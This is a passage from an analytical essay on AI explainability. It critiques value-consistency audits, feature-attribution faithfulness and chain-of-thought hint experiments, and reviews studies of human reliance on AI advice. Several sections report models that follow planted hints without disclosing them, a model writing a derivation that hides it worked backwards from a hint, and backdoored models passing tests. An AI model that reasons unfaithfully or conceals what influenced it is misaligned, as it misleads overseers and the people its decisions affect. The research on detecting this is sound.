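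Four models chose universalism most often and four chose security. In scenarios about defence, six of the eight models chose security in at least 95 percent of the comparisons that included it. Six models ranked government regulators as the most trusted source. Lee reports seven, but in the detailed results DeepSeek V3.2 ranks international bodies first. All eight ranked anonymous sources last.

Lee also considers whether a model's choices are stable, and calls it "integrity hallucination" when a model makes different value judgements on scenarios with the same structure. Lee proposes diagnosing this by combining two scores. Test-retest reliability is how often a model gives the same answer when asked an identical question again. The scenario replication score is how stable its choice is across three separately written versions of a dilemma.

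| Repeats of one question | Different versions of a dilemma | Lee's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | Answers agree | A genuine value hierarchy |
| Answers agree | Answers vary | Sensitivity to framing |
| Answers vary | Answers agree | Random noise |
| Answers vary | Answers vary | No coherent hierarchy |

Take a model that answers A, A and B to three versions of one dilemma. The three answers form three pairs, and only the pair A and A agrees, so the model scores 0.33 if the score is the share of agreeing pairs. Lee states no formula, but gives 0.33 as the lowest possible replication score, which fits this way of counting. (The fit may be accidental, since Lee gives the same minimum for a score based on five versions, where pairwise agreement between two-way choices can't fall below 0.4.)

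A model that answered at random would score 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.5 is no evidence of stable values. Of the eight equally likely sequences of three answers, two are unanimous and score 1, while the other six score 0.33.

If both scores measure pairwise agreement, the diagnosis of random noise (unstable repeats but stable versions) should almost never occur. Suppose a model chooses A with probability *p* on one version of a dilemma and *q* on another. Two runs of the first version agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and one run of each version agrees with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Averaged over the two versions, agreement on repeats exceeds agreement between versions by (*p* − *q*)², which is never negative. Noise that makes a model disagree with itself on the same question will therefore make it disagree at least as often across versions. If an auditor did find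 unstable repeats with stable versions, a more likely reason is that the provider had changed the model between the two rounds of testing, which were three to four weeks apart in the eight-model study.

### What the consistency figures mean

Lee reports that an earlier study of ten models found consistency rates of 62 to 94 percent across pairs of values. The later paper that quotes this range does not define the consistency rate. The earlier study tested only values and collected 113,400 responses, according to *AI Integrity and the PRISM Framework* (2026).

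If the rate is pairwise agreement, the lower end of 62 percent is only 12 points above the 50 percent expected from random answering. A model that chose one side three times in four would score about 62 percent, and one that chose it 97 times in 100 would score about 94 percent. The upper end would therefore be good evidence of a stable preference, but the lower end would suggest a mild leaning. If the rate is instead how often all three answers agree, random answering would average only 25 percent, so 62 percent would be stronger evidence of a preference.

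The eight-model study reports a lower range of scores but uses a clearer measure. Lee counts a set of five versions as consistent only if all five answers agree, which happened in 57.4 to 69.2 percent of sets. Random answers would all agree in 6.25 percent of sets. A model that chose its favoured side nine times in ten would be consistent in about 59 percent, so these models have real leanings.

Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers agreed in 100 percent of sets. Five answers to a question with two options always include at least three that agree, even if each is chosen by a coin flip, so this result is not evidence for Lee's conclusion that the models have genuine preferences.

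When Lee repeated identical prompts, the answers matched 91.7 to 98.6 percent of the time. Lee concludes that models change their choices mainly because of how the dilemma is framed, not because of random variation. But the models write the dilemmas themselves. One version of a medical conflict between security and universalism might be about quarantining a traveller, and the next about sending vaccines abroad during a shortage. A thoughtful person could choose security in one and universalism in the other. Lee acknowledges that the models did not face identical dilemmas, and that a model might write stories that favour what it already tends to choose. The scores therefore reflect both inconsistency and reasonable attention to detail.

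A stricter version of this test, which holds the facts fixed and changes only the wording, would be useful to decision subjects. If two loan officers describe the same applicant in different words and the model accepts one description but refuses the other, the applicant has a legitimate complaint. Researchers with no connection to Lee also treat consistency as important. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) uses the consistency of a model's expressed beliefs to assess whether its values match those people want, and criticises benchmarks that leave out the ambiguity of real debates.

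### Whether ethics and safety judge only outcomes

Lee argues that a new framing is necessary because ethics, safety and alignment all evaluate outputs and leave the reasoning unexamined. This is a fair criticism of benchmarks that only count harmful answers, but not of ethics or safety as a whole. Vredenburgh argues that institutions should provide the rule behind a decision and the reasons for it, and Lazar holds that a good outcome does not excuse a lack of proper procedure. Safety researchers read chains of thought and study networks' internal activity because good behaviour can mislead them.

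The other two works on integrity also contradict the claim. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of where training data came from and searching inside models for malicious patterns. Kasneci and Kasneci want systems to show the exact passages they relied on and to separate evidence from inference. They also want a record, for each action, of the evidence the system used, how uncertain it was and which rule authorised the action. An auditor could learn more about a particular decision from such a record than from a general ranking of the model's values.

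The original part of Lee's proposal is the more limited aim of measuring values, evidence standards and trust in sources separately, and in the same way for every model, so that buyers can compare models. A hospital might want to know that GPT-5 Nano chose systematic reviews in 97 percent of the comparisons that included them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose lived experience more often than any other type of evidence.

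Even this comparison may not be reliable. In *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (Lee, 2026), another working paper from April, all seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, rank lived experience in the bottom half. Grok 4.1 Fast ranks power fifth out of ten in the eight-model study but ninth or tenth in this one. The two studies divided severity and deadlines differently, which may have affected the results, but a hospital choosing a model would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

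### Consistent choices and verified reasoning

Lee objects that evaluating outputs cannot distinguish a system that reasoned coherently from one that matched surface patterns. The objection also applies to forced-choice tests, because a choice between A and B is an output. A short program that always picked whichever value was higher on a ranked list of the ten would get perfect scores on repeated questions and on different versions of them, without reasoning about anything. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly warns against concluding that an AI system has expert-level mathematical reasoning because it can solve olympiad problems.

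A ranking also cannot verify any single decision. A lender's model might choose official records over anonymous posts in every test and still refuse an applicant because of another customer's missed payment. Someone would have to look at the file to catch this. The tests also cannot rule out tampering, which Lee's definition excludes. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it can score the same as a clean copy if the tests never include the trigger.

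The best independent evidence on coherence comes from *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). Lazar is the philosopher who argued for publicity. The paper responds to the 2025 claim by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models develop coherent values, and not to Lee. Ajayi and colleagues point out that fitting a scale of preferences to a fixed set of choices proves little unless the preferences carry over to new cases.

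They built 100 "ladders" of seven options, each varying one feature that makes an option better or worse. One ladder runs from a person feeling faintly content for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. They compared every rung with 30 unrelated alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. If a model chooses ten minutes of ordinary happiness over saving the alligator, it should not reject ten minutes of greater happiness for the same alternative.

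In MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online summary of the results, the models chose between two rungs on a ladder of increasingly good options and picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. When a ladder option was compared with an outside alternative, the chance of choosing the ladder option never fell as it improved in only 59.5 percent of comparisons. So a model can look almost perfectly coherent on one forced-choice test and much less coherent on a related one. Reasoning before answering generally helped, raising the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3 to 58.2 percent.

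The measure is strict because a single small dip counts as a failure, so Ajayi and colleagues add gentler ones. The strict measure can also be too generous. A model that always prefers the alligator passes, because its chance of choosing the ladder option is always zero and so never falls.

The wording of a test can also change the result. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), researchers asked two models which of 16 values mattered more to them and compared their answers with the actions they chose in dilemmas. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly and first in their choices. Lee's prompts combine the two methods by presenting a dilemma and labelling each option with the value it represents, so the model may simply pick the value that sounds better.

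Models' training data probably also includes writing about Schwartz's values. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) discusses the concern that models' results on established questionnaires, including Schwartz's, may reflect text they were trained on. Lee uses Schwartz's categories rather than his questionnaire, so the problem may be smaller, but a model could still reproduce the profile that the literature presents as normal.

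Lee plans a test for early 2027 that would address several of these doubts. It would use a model's profile to predict the model's free-form answers to new scenarios, and would count as a success if more than 65 percent of the predictions were right. Lee concedes that nobody has yet validated the link between a model's position in these rankings and its behavior in ordinary use.

### Who can verify the verifier

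Lee founded and runs the AI Integrity Organization, the Geneva nonprofit that carries out the evaluations, and discloses this in all three papers. In a profile on the funding site Manifund, Lee describes promoting the organisation's integrity index "as a global audit standard". This makes independent checks more important, though it doesn't make the results wrong. No independent reply to the proposal seems to have appeared yet.

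Outsiders would struggle to carry out such checks because the organisation does not release its scenario texts, scoring algorithms or thresholds, although Lee writes that any party running the same benchmark could reproduce a model's results. The Center for AI Safety publishes the exact wording of the prompts in its own forced-choice test, and a proposal to make AI systems verifiable should disclose at least that much.

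### The consistent but harmful system

A lender's model might put the lender's security above applicants' welfare and accept neighbours' rumours as evidence against anyone born abroad, and do so in every field, at every level of severity and in every version of the test. Lee accepts that a system consistently applying harmful values satisfies the integrity criterion, and concludes that integrity is necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI.

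Measuring such a model would still be worthwhile, because a regulator who saw its ranking could refuse to approve it. But the regulator would have to judge that the values were wrong, and the procedural standard deliberately leaves that judgement out. Consistency can even increase the harm, because a consistent model with these values would treat every applicant it was biased against unfairly, while an erratic one would do so only to some.

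Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an autonomous system only if its values are both reasonable and coherent enough for its choice in one situation to indicate its choice in another. This supports Lee's claim that coherence is necessary, at least for systems that act on their own. It is less clear that every trustworthy system needs a ranking of values, since the lender's scoring formula has none and anyone can check it by hand. Lee limits the concept of AI integrity to systems that give reasons for their outputs, mainly large language models.

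In practice, the proposal does not stay neutral about values. Lee lists 27 warning signs in a model's rankings, including power entering the top five and universalism falling below fifth place. GPT-5 Nano triggers the most, partly because its top preferences are so strong and hold across every professional field. Lee classifies its profile as "systematically dangerous", but had described the same model's profile as coherent in the eight-model study. The thresholds for the rankings come from what most of the seven tested models have in common, so a harmful preference shared by all seven would have become part of the baseline.

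## Whether an explanation must be true to the system

An applicant reading a refusal letter, an engineer reading a chain of thought and a regulator reading a model's ranked values all assume that the explanation describes what happened inside the system. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output, and an unfaithful one can still be very convincing.

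The lender's formula gave our applicant 5 points when she needed 6. Suppose the lender tells her that her income is too low for the size of the loan. That explanation is plausible, because many lenders reason that way, but it is unfaithful, because the formula doesn't include loan size. If the lender mentions only the missed payment, the explanation is faithful but incomplete, because her income and address counted too. If the lender used a neural network instead, a record of every calculation would be faithful and complete but useless to her.

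Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four requirements. Each stated step must make a difference to the output, the output must depend on the stated reasons and not on hidden ones, the account must include every critical cause, and the steps must meet proper standards of reasoning, such as logic. They call the four jointly necessary but concede that the last is not strict, because a model can reason badly. That seems right, since if a lender's model favored applicants because they were Capricorns, a faithful explanation would have to report that bad reason. They also allow an explanation to simplify, leaving out some calculations, as long as it gets the important causes and their relations right.

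### Changing what the explanation names

To test an explanation, researchers change something it names and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the lender blames the missed payment, someone can delete it from her record and run the formula again. The score rises from 5 to 9, so the claim passes. Blaming her postcode would fail the test, because changing it does not affect the score. To test whether an explanation is complete, researchers change things the lender did not mention. Here, one more year at her address would also reverse the refusal, so the explanation is incomplete. Researchers can test an explanation of a network in the same way, by suppressing a pattern of activity inside it.

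A change that doesn't alter the decision is harder to interpret. An applicant with the same income and address but two missed payments scores 1 point. Deleting one missed payment raises her score to 5, but the lender still refuses her. Anyone who looked only at the decision would conclude that the missed payment hadn't mattered, although it had lowered her score by 4 points.

Language models raise a similar problem, because they can often reach an answer in several ways. Barez and colleagues recount a test in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12, perhaps because it had memorised the fact. Deleting a step can also change the answer only because the remaining text is unlike anything the model would write.

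*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a more basic criticism, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. This matters more to an engineer than to an applicant, who mainly wants to know which facts the result depended on.

### When attributions mislead

Feature attributions may not predict what happens when an input changes, even though they seem well suited to this kind of test because they put a number on each input. Suppose two networks treat income and missed payments exactly as the formula does and differ only in the points they give for years at one address.

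| Years at current address | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from network A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Points from network B | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The applicant has lived at her address for three years. Compared with someone who has lived at theirs for ten, her time there accounts for 3 − 5 = −2 points in both networks. She might reasonably decide to stay there and apply again next year. This would raise her total to 6 with network A and get her the loan, but lower it to 4 with network B.

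Another kind of attribution measures how steeply the score rises or falls at the applicant's position, and it would give different results for the two networks. For network B, the lender could therefore truthfully report either that her short stay had lowered her score by 2 points or that a slightly longer stay would lower it by another point. Attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things, and the person who receives the number may not know what it measures.

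Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem with the two networks is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete, in their sense, if the shares add up to the gap between the output and the average output for the reference cases. This is separate from whether an explanation leaves anything out. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a plain sum of separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the reference case to the case in question.

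Suppose someone uses these attributions to judge whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a rising model and specificity the chance of recognising a falling one, each measured on the model where the judgement does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Always answering "rising" achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee better results than these. The proof generalises the table above. For any two behaviours near the applicant, one can build a model with each behaviour and make the two models' attributions equal by adjusting how the models behave further from the applicant.

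The theorem applies to models that can bend like this, such as neural networks, but not to the lender's formula, whose attributions are reliable. It also describes the worst case, which real networks might seldom reach. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for one very simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution contradicts the direction of the slope more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved one feature of a test example at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and slope-based methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images they too were comparable to guessing.

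One research team concluded that certain eligibility rules for clinical trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit because the rules' Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) were close to zero. That may well be true, but a Shapley value near zero does not establish it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For our applicant, this means entering four years instead of three and reading the new score. The result is a counterfactual explanation, so the faithfulness test and the explanation are the same thing.

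*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose people who have lived at one address for a long time have usually also kept one bank account for a long time. The lender could then train two equally accurate models, one relying more on the address and the other on the account. A faithful ranking has to put the address first for one model and the account first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

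A lender that retrains its model may therefore have to give the same applicant a different main reason for its decision, even though neither her circumstances nor the model's accuracy has changed. Both explanations could be faithful, but she might fairly ask why her loan should depend on which model the lender happened to end up with, and neither explanation would answer that.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving the group as a whole a share of the credit for the output. The lender would then report that the applicant's short history counted against her, without dividing the blame between her address and her account. This explanation is less precise but more likely to still hold after the model is retrained.

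### Planting a hint

Language models can state reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences. To test those reasons, researchers most commonly ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which used six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it followed it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting such hints, they mentioned doing so less than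 2 percent of the time.

Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model's written reasoning left out how it got its answer. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation that ended at 4. Researchers traced the network's activity and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

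Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7 percent of them, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. This rate was not reliably higher for larger models, but it varied widely with the kind of hint.

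| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when followed |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

(The remaining hint, which reordered the options, changed too few answers to compare.) If the pattern carries over to real decisions, models may often fail to mention what influenced them. Loan files rarely contain anything like a stolen answer key, but many contain an earlier decision or a senior colleague's opinion, which resemble the hints that the models mentioned least.

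The rates vary between experiments, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39 percent of the time in Anthropic's experiment, 59 percent in another that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8 percent in Young's. Young suggests that the last figure is higher than Anthropic's because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed and acknowledgement was defined more broadly. The rates also depend on how responses are judged. When Young first searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 percent.

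Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for hint-related words, which appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young infers that models recognise the hint and suppress it. But they may have left it out because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. Either way, an auditor who can read the chain of thought may learn about an influence that an applicant who receives only the answer will not.

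Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for logical contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give a plausible argument each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations with counterfactual experiments and reports examples in which the chain of thought omits important parts of the decision, but it leaves a systematic count to future work.

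*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) contains the test closest to our lender's case. It covers hiring, university admissions and loans, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The test looks for attributes, such as gender or race, that shift a model's decisions more than chance would, then excludes any mentioned in the model's reasoning. This leaves the biases that nobody would discover by reading the explanations.

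### Whether silence is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to the 2025 version of Barez and colleagues' paper, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint experiments do not distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. A network does many things at once, and any account in words must leave most of them out. A chain of thought might omit the hint and still describe reasoning that the model used.

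They reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 percent of the chains failed the hint test. When they replaced each failed chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one, so those chains had evidently contributed something. They also asked each question 128 times to see whether a model that omitted the hint once would mention it on another attempt. For one model and the professor hint, they estimated a chance close to 90 percent that the model would mention the hint at least once in 16 attempts.

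This last result is weaker than it looks. If a model had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint on each independent attempt, it would have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with more attempts fits incompleteness better than luck, but luck alone would also produce a rise unless the chance of a mention on each attempt were zero or one. Their automated judge also had a precision of 36 percent, so most of the chains it flagged as mentioning the hint probably didn't, and a single false alarm among 16 attempts would count as a success. Even if the result held, an applicant gets only one letter, which may omit what another attempt would have mentioned.

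Their better evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of the professor hint, but that did not mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable in all three small models, so the text carried part of the hint's influence.

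But a text can help cause a decision and still mislead its reader. Suppose a loan officer notes in the file that he doubts the applicant, and the model, influenced by his note, writes that her income is modest and her credit history short. Those sentences then help push the model towards refusal, but the applicant who reads them will argue about her income, unaware that the officer's note prompted them. The explanation misleads her whether we call it incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava would, or unfaithful, as Barez and colleagues would because they require every critical cause.

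*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning to see whether they carry through to its answer, and reports that the reasoning affects the answer more when the task is harder. This fits the argument for monitoring chains of thought, which concerns complicated plans. It is less encouraging for the lender, because weighing three facts about an applicant takes few steps, and a model could probably do it without writing anything down.

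Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a model's written reasons are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers first trusted chains of thought because models that wrote out their steps got more questions right and the text looked like reasoning, but they judged the text by whether the answer was right. Many researchers still trust it. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, and it classified 217 of the papers as relying on the text as a true account of a model's computation. The share was 14 of 35 in medicine and 14 of 37 in autonomous robotics. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, which is too few papers to tell whether the share differs from the average.

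### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it is a mistake to try to explain opaque models when the stakes are high, and that such decisions should rest on models people can read. A post-hoc explanation, she says, only approximates the model, since one that matched it perfectly would make the original unnecessary.

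Testing a simple stand-in against the network on new cases is of limited help. The lender can identify the applicants for whom the two give different results and withhold the explanation from them. For the other applicants, the stand-in may reach the same result using different information, such as the address where the network used the bank account.

Rudin also argues that a carefully built simple, readable model usually performs about as well as a complicated one when each input already means something, as income and missed payments do. The pneumonia network's win over the readable rules is weak evidence against her, because the mistake about asthma improved scores on the test data. The scores were therefore a poor guide to which model would have been better at deciding whom to admit. A lender can settle the matter for its own customers by building both kinds of model and comparing them.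 A lender that has never tried this can't justify an opaque model by saying it is more accurate.

The argument has less force for language models, because nobody has a readable model that can do the same work. Barez and colleagues discuss research in which networks trained with far fewer active connections had circuits that were easier to identify. But such a network would have to be much larger than an ordinary one to perform as well, which is currently impractical. A bank can still have a language model extract the figures from an applicant's documents and leave the decision to a formula, so that any mistake by the language model appears in the file as a wrong number that the applicant can correct.

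### Explanations as approximations

Oh accepts much of Rudin's description of post-hoc methods but rejects her conclusion. A completely accurate account of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and a simpler account must be false in places. Scientists routinely use models that leave out friction or treat populations as uniform, and they learn from them because they know roughly where the simplification fails. Oh calls this attitude bounded factivity, which means accepting a claim as true within openly stated limits.

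Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue and used attribution methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The best model relied on nerve structures and on two cell types other than the insulin-producing cells that usually get the most attention. The explanations also led the researchers to look at fat cells. When the researchers measured the tissue directly, they found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, even after controlling for age, sex and weight.

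Even if the attributions misdescribed the network, the finding about fat cells would still stand, because the researchers checked it against the tissue. The explanation only had to suggest something worth checking. Oh limits the defence to scientific models of this kind, excluding generative models and questions of ethical obligation, and admits that nobody has yet worked out how to measure whether an explanation is within its bounds.

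These limits matter because Oh also makes an argument that could apply much more widely. A readable model simplifies the world and a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so it seems arbitrary to accept one simplification and reject the other. This is persuasive for science, but a loan decision is different. A lender's readable formula may describe only crudely who repays, but it is exactly what decided the applicant's case, whereas a simplified account of a neural network only roughly describes what decided it. The applicant cannot correct that account by studying repayment, because she is asking what the lender's system did.

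Oh, like Barez and colleagues, observes that researchers can examine a network's internal states in a way that they cannot examine a human mind. This weakens the reply that human minds are opaque too. Oh sees it as a reason to think that post-hoc explanations could become more rigorous than an expert's account of her own intuition. Barez and colleagues use it to justify holding models to a higher standard than people, who do not normally go through training that could teach them to hide their objectives. If someone can test an explanation with reasonable effort, it is hard to see why the person relying on it should accept it untested.

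### What a false explanation costs

Suppose the lender refuses our applicant because of another customer's missed payment but tells her the reason was her income. She will appeal with new payslips, and the reviewer will agree that her income is modest and never open the payment record. The false explanation makes the refusal harder to contest than no explanation would, because without one she might have asked to see the whole file.

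An explanation can offer recourse even if it is not entirely faithful to the system. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that another year at her address will get her the loan, and it does, she has lost little by not knowing how the network works. But the advice has to be true of the model, and it has to stay true until she reapplies. A lender that retrains its model every few months cannot assume that it will.

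Engineers who rely on an explanation that is untrue to the system lose time, and sometimes the harm is much greater. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies her as a static sign, while the car's chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. The engineers would look for a detection failure and leave the classification fault in place. A monitor that checks chains of thought for signs of sabotage can still work with less faithful explanations, as long as the text usually includes some incriminating part of the truth.

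An integrity standard leaves the least room for unfaithful explanations, because they describe a process the system did not use to reach its decision. A model could cite official records in every decision yet base each one on something it never mentions. To check for this, an auditor would have to alter the records and see whether the decisions changed.

Courts and doctors sometimes don't need an explanation to be faithful to the system. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to a similar case in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check that explanation against the patient's symptoms, and if it holds, she has good grounds for treatment however the model reached the diagnosis. Similarly, a court deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit can apply the conditions to the facts itself. But if the claimant alleges racial discrimination,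 the court needs to know what happened to people with the same file but a different race, even if the agency's stated ground is good.

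## Whether explanations improve decisions, and whether tested performance can replace them

A doctor who compares a model's explanation with her patient's symptoms may catch a wrong diagnosis, but the explanation may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing to her. Researchers have run many experiments, mostly on users of AI advice, to find out which happens more often.

Users show appropriate reliance if they follow advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. The usual argument for explaining advice is that it helps users tell right advice from wrong.

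### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer mistakes

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 files with a model that is right about 80 of them. The officer can only accept or refuse, so overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. The lender then adds explanations, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
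| Wrong recommendations overruled (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 74 |

The lender could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions by four percentage points. But the officer was there to catch the model's mistakes, and now catches fewer of them.

If *a* is the model's accuracy, *r* the rate at which the officer follows right advice and *w* the rate at which he follows wrong advice, then

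share of correct decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

In the example, explanations raise *r* from 75 to 85 percent and *w* from 50 to 70 percent. This improves the officer's accuracy only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. With a model that is right half the time, the same change would lower his accuracy from 62.5 to 57.5 percent. If explanations raised both rates equally, they would seem useful with any model that was right more than half the time, even if they did not help him identify which recommendations to doubt.

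An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its experiment used only cases where the advice was correct, so anything that made people more likely to accept the advice would have produced the same benefit.

### Experiments with highlighted words and images

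Several early studies found that people decided better when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1 percent alone and 74.6 percent with the AI's help, but they would have scored 87.0 percent, the same as the AI alone, if they had accepted all its recommendations.

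Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who got help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted phrases in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

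On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 percent, and people who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other tasks either, but they made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was right.

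Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people did better with an explanation of its answer than with the confidence score alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, so people learned to rely on the AI less. The researchers also showed people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with doubtful recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

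A randomised experiment with clinicians had a similar result to the one with crowd workers reading beer reviews. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. They then saw AI predictions, some from an ordinary model and some from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations.

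| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations made no statistically significant difference to clinicians' accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were with no AI.

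*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 percent, but the further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias, so the medical evidence is weaker than the number of publications suggests.

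*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Results did not differ significantly according to whether the AI gave explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers shift their attention to other factors. This comparison was across experiments that also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

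The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need help are the least able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

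### Explanations written by language models

Readers have to work out for themselves why a highlighted phrase matters. A language model can write out a whole argument in plain English, which might make its explanations more informative or only more persuasive.

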